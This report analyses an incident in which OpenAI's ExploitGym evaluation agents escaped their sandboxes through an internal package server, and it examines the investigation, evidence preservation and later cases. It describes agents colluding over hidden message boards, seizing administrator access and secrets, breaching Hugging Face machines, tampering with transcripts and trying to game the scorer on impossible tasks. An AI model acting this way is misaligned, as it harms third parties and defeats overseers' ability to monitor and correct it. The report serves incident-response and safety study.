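OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software fault into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's research network. Some agents found they could also use this server to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

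On 27 June, a tool raised an alert after detecting scanning inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and linked it to agents that were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines, but the run continued.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it failed. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. These were sound first steps because they ended the agents' use of that server and kept the contents of its disk. A rebuilt server was running at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after OpenAI opened the incident.

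Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again by another route through the same server. By that afternoon, they had started a new message board.

The rebuild closed the route that responders knew about. It also wiped the old message board, unintentionally according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some record of the board evidently survived, since OpenAI could later date its first message to 12 May. But a record doesn't help with the decision to restart unless someone reads it first. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Another internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and responders had come across the board on 27 June.

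A closer reading might have revealed two causes that a new server couldn't remove. The model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI's later review found that serious unauthorised communication had increased during one of the model's training runs, so the habit was in its weights.

The other cause was in the test. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board came from this group. The ratio of the two rates is

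(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that a model had solved. Agents with apparently impossible tasks went looking for other ways to pass, and the evaluations that resumed on 7 July still contained such tasks.

OpenAI reached these findings in hindsight, after weeks of work, and it would be unfair to expect responders to reach them in two days. But the responders could have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were writing to one another. If nobody knew, restarting with a few closely watched runs would have been safer than running the experiments that followed, which launched tens of thousands of agents.

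### Evidence within the agents' reach

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found secrets that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. An investigator would have wanted those files as evidence, but leaving them on a live system let other agents use the secrets. Engineers should therefore copy such material to an isolated store, replace every secret it contains and then remove the original. OpenAI couldn't have done this earlier, because it didn't yet know about the theft. Replacing the server's keys on a regular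 schedule might still have made the leftover secrets useless.

A security alert arrived at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An investigator therefore also has to consider whether the sensors' later records are reliable. OpenAI's table of events lists a clean-up at 17:11 that deleted programs and disks the agents had created, but not who or what carried it out. Waiting to stop a system can therefore allow evidence to be destroyed as well as prolong the harm.

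In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. The agents had also kept files in an account with an outside storage service. OpenAI preserved those files through a controlled process before removing them from public view.

The same day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the preserved files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. These matches strongly suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files, the companies might have taken much longer to make the connection. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement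 on 21 July.

Responders can often contain an incident in a way that erases less evidence. The table lists some common steps alongside alternatives that are general practice in incident response.

| Quick repair | What it can erase | Alternative that keeps more |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a server in place | Messages, temporary files and programs in memory | Disconnect it, keep its disk and build the replacement beside it |
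| Reinstall a compromised machine | Everything the intruder left on it | Copy its memory and disk first |
| Delete an account | Its permissions and settings | Disable it and export its settings |
| Delete stolen files from a public site | The link to their source | Download and hash them, then remove them |
| Replace a stolen password | The chance to recognise later attempts to use it | Replace it, but keep its identifier and log each failed attempt |
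| Delete a dangerous model | Any chance to repeat the behaviour | Lock its weights away |

OpenAI used several of these alternatives. It also reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began fully rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. It doesn't report whether it copied the machines' memory and disks first, so outsiders can't judge how much evidence that step destroyed.

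OpenAI dealt with the model itself last. By 23 July, it had shut down the reported workloads that used this family of research models and locked away their weights. It found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began encrypting them with new keys. Six days is a long time for a version of a suspect model to run unnoticed, and an inventory of each stored version and every program using it would have made the search easier.

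Locking the weights away kept the model from causing further harm without destroying it. But outside investigators couldn't question the model or rerun the incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. A few approved researchers might have been able to study the model while keeping it contained, by working in a sealed room with no network connection and logging every test. This arrangement would have been difficult to justify in July, when the same model had just escaped from a sandbox.

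### What METR and Redwood could reconstruct

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July.

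These records were good enough to show how the attack developed. One agent started the main board on the evening of 8 July because it thought its task was impossible. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR could also compare what the agents did with the reasons they had written down. Many knew the attack was outside their task but went ahead because other agents were doing it or because they thought it would help the group.

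METR and OpenAI drew somewhat different conclusions about the motive. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main motive. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make a stolen answer look legitimate. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't.

The right repair depends on why the agents broke in. If they wanted solutions, hiding the solutions would help. If they wanted to deceive a scorer, removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for reporting them would help more. OpenAI now plans to train its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. An investigator with only network logs would have found the same break-in but learned little about the motive.

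The written reasoning is also relevant to California's law, SB 53. METR found that agents often tried to fool automated checks but rarely seemed concerned with deceiving people. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether the agents had deceived their *developer*, and whether ExploitGym was an evaluation designed to provoke this behaviour. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention a filing under SB 53 or any of the other rules.

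#### Testing whether the records were complete

The evidence OpenAI first supplied was very incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for known signs of the intrusion, a method that favours activity investigators already know about. To test the selection, METR took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and could trace only 25%.

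OpenAI then broadened its search to any ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the board, and found 1,196, some of which METR already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, but could not explain the remaining one.

With one failure in 100, an investigator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 4.7% of messages came from agents outside the collection. If the six likely matches are correct, this fits METR's estimate that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

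Other investigators can use the same check whenever they have two records of the same events. In the hypothetical case, they could sample 100 outside connections from the network log and look for each one in the agent's transcript. The check can't reveal an event missing from both records.

#### The gaps

METR estimates that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is lower than the share of authors covered because some transcripts were incomplete. Some ended early, and others lost material when an agent's container reset to an earlier state, which also reset the agent's memory. The board was outside the container, so it survived the reset. One agent later found messages on the board under its own name that it couldn't remember sending.

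The transcripts also had no time for each action. METR looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a clock command, and estimated the rest from their position in the transcript. If entries *i*₁ and *i*₂ have known times *t*₁ and *t*₂, the estimated time of an entry *i* between them is

*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*i* − *i*₁) / (*i*₂ − *i*₁)

If entry 100 is at 10:00 and entry 200 is at 10:50, the formula puts entry 150 at 10:25. But if a single command right after entry 100 took half an hour and the other steps were equally quick, entry 150 happened at about 10:40. METR checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI and found it accurate in most cases. Still, an error of 15 minutes could make a message appear to come before the discovery it announced. A timestamp of a few bytes on each entry would have avoided the problem.

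METR's copy of the board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server, so they could already have edited old messages. METR found attempts at deletion but none that succeeded, and considers a major alteration unlikely. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This conflicts with METR's finding of alterations in about 7% of transcripts, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

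The period before the first repair is much harder to check. METR received one transcript from before the 6 July wipe and no message-board activity between 26 June and the wipe. OpenAI assured METR that nothing critical to the incident was missing. The company had preserved the old server's storage, but that didn't give outsiders a record they could examine.

The record also doesn't show why the attack ended. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs but doesn't know what. A person may have cancelled the evaluation for an unrelated reason, or a machine may have failed. A log of what operators and scheduling software did to each run would probably show the cause. Without one, nobody can tell how much further the attack would have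 gone.

#### Relying on another model to read the evidence

The volume of material was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, the whole set contained 2.6 billion, and a person reading 300 tokens a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 80 years to finish. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

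GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out.

People checked selected passages, and the rough outline of events also agrees with accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Negative findings, such as the absence of more serious deception, are less certain because nothing in the results would show that the reader had missed something. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check because it would have had no part in the incident, although it might have made similar mistakes.

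The investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company set the investigation's scope, supplied the data and could redact confidential information, though METR says that any redaction important to its conclusions was marked. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps, which greatly improved the result. A less willing company could have stopped after the first 285 transcripts.

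### Three later cases

Investigators can find old incidents only if the records still exist. OpenAI's agents accessed Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June, but OpenAI found this out only 54 days later, on 11 August, when it reviewed past activity. With 30-day retention, the relevant transcripts would have been gone by 18 July, two days before OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have been long enough, but it doesn't apply to this kind of testing.

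Anthropic also audited its records of 141,006 past evaluation runs. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed breaches of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A review of this size has to use software to select which runs people read, because reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person 23,501 hours, or about 13 working years.

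An audit of every run avoids the selection problem in OpenAI's first set of transcripts, as long as the search can detect misconduct that nobody expected. It also gives the total number of runs to compare the cases with. But three organisations in 141,006 runs isn't a rate of misconduct, because several runs may have reached the same organisation and the audit may have missed others. A company that keeps the transcripts can repeat the search when it has a better detector.

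The training run that reached the internet on 20 September had the opposite problem. A person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

| Case | Time before the company noticed | How it noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 days to connect it to OpenAI's agents | A security alert, then preserved files |
| Medicare, 18 June | 54 days | Review of past activity |
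| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | Up to about three months or more | Audit of past runs |
| Training run, 20 September | 15 minutes at most | Live monitoring |

In August, OpenAI had announced a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was one of these, the response took at least four times as long as the rule allows. The reviewers may have waited to see what the agent would do next, or because they feared losing days of expensive training.

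Freezing the run with its memory intact reduces both concerns, because the run can continue if the alert turns out to be false. In the hypothetical case, copying the agent's state adds about 3 seconds. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to stop the runs after an alert, and in September it took about two hours after a person had begun to look. Skipping the copy would not have made either response noticeably faster.

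Large training runs and whole clusters take longer to copy, but a company can still let the person on call freeze any run immediately and require a second person's approval to delete its data or rebuild its machines. This rule would have let the responder on 27 June stop the evaluation without first deciding whether the agents were dangerous.
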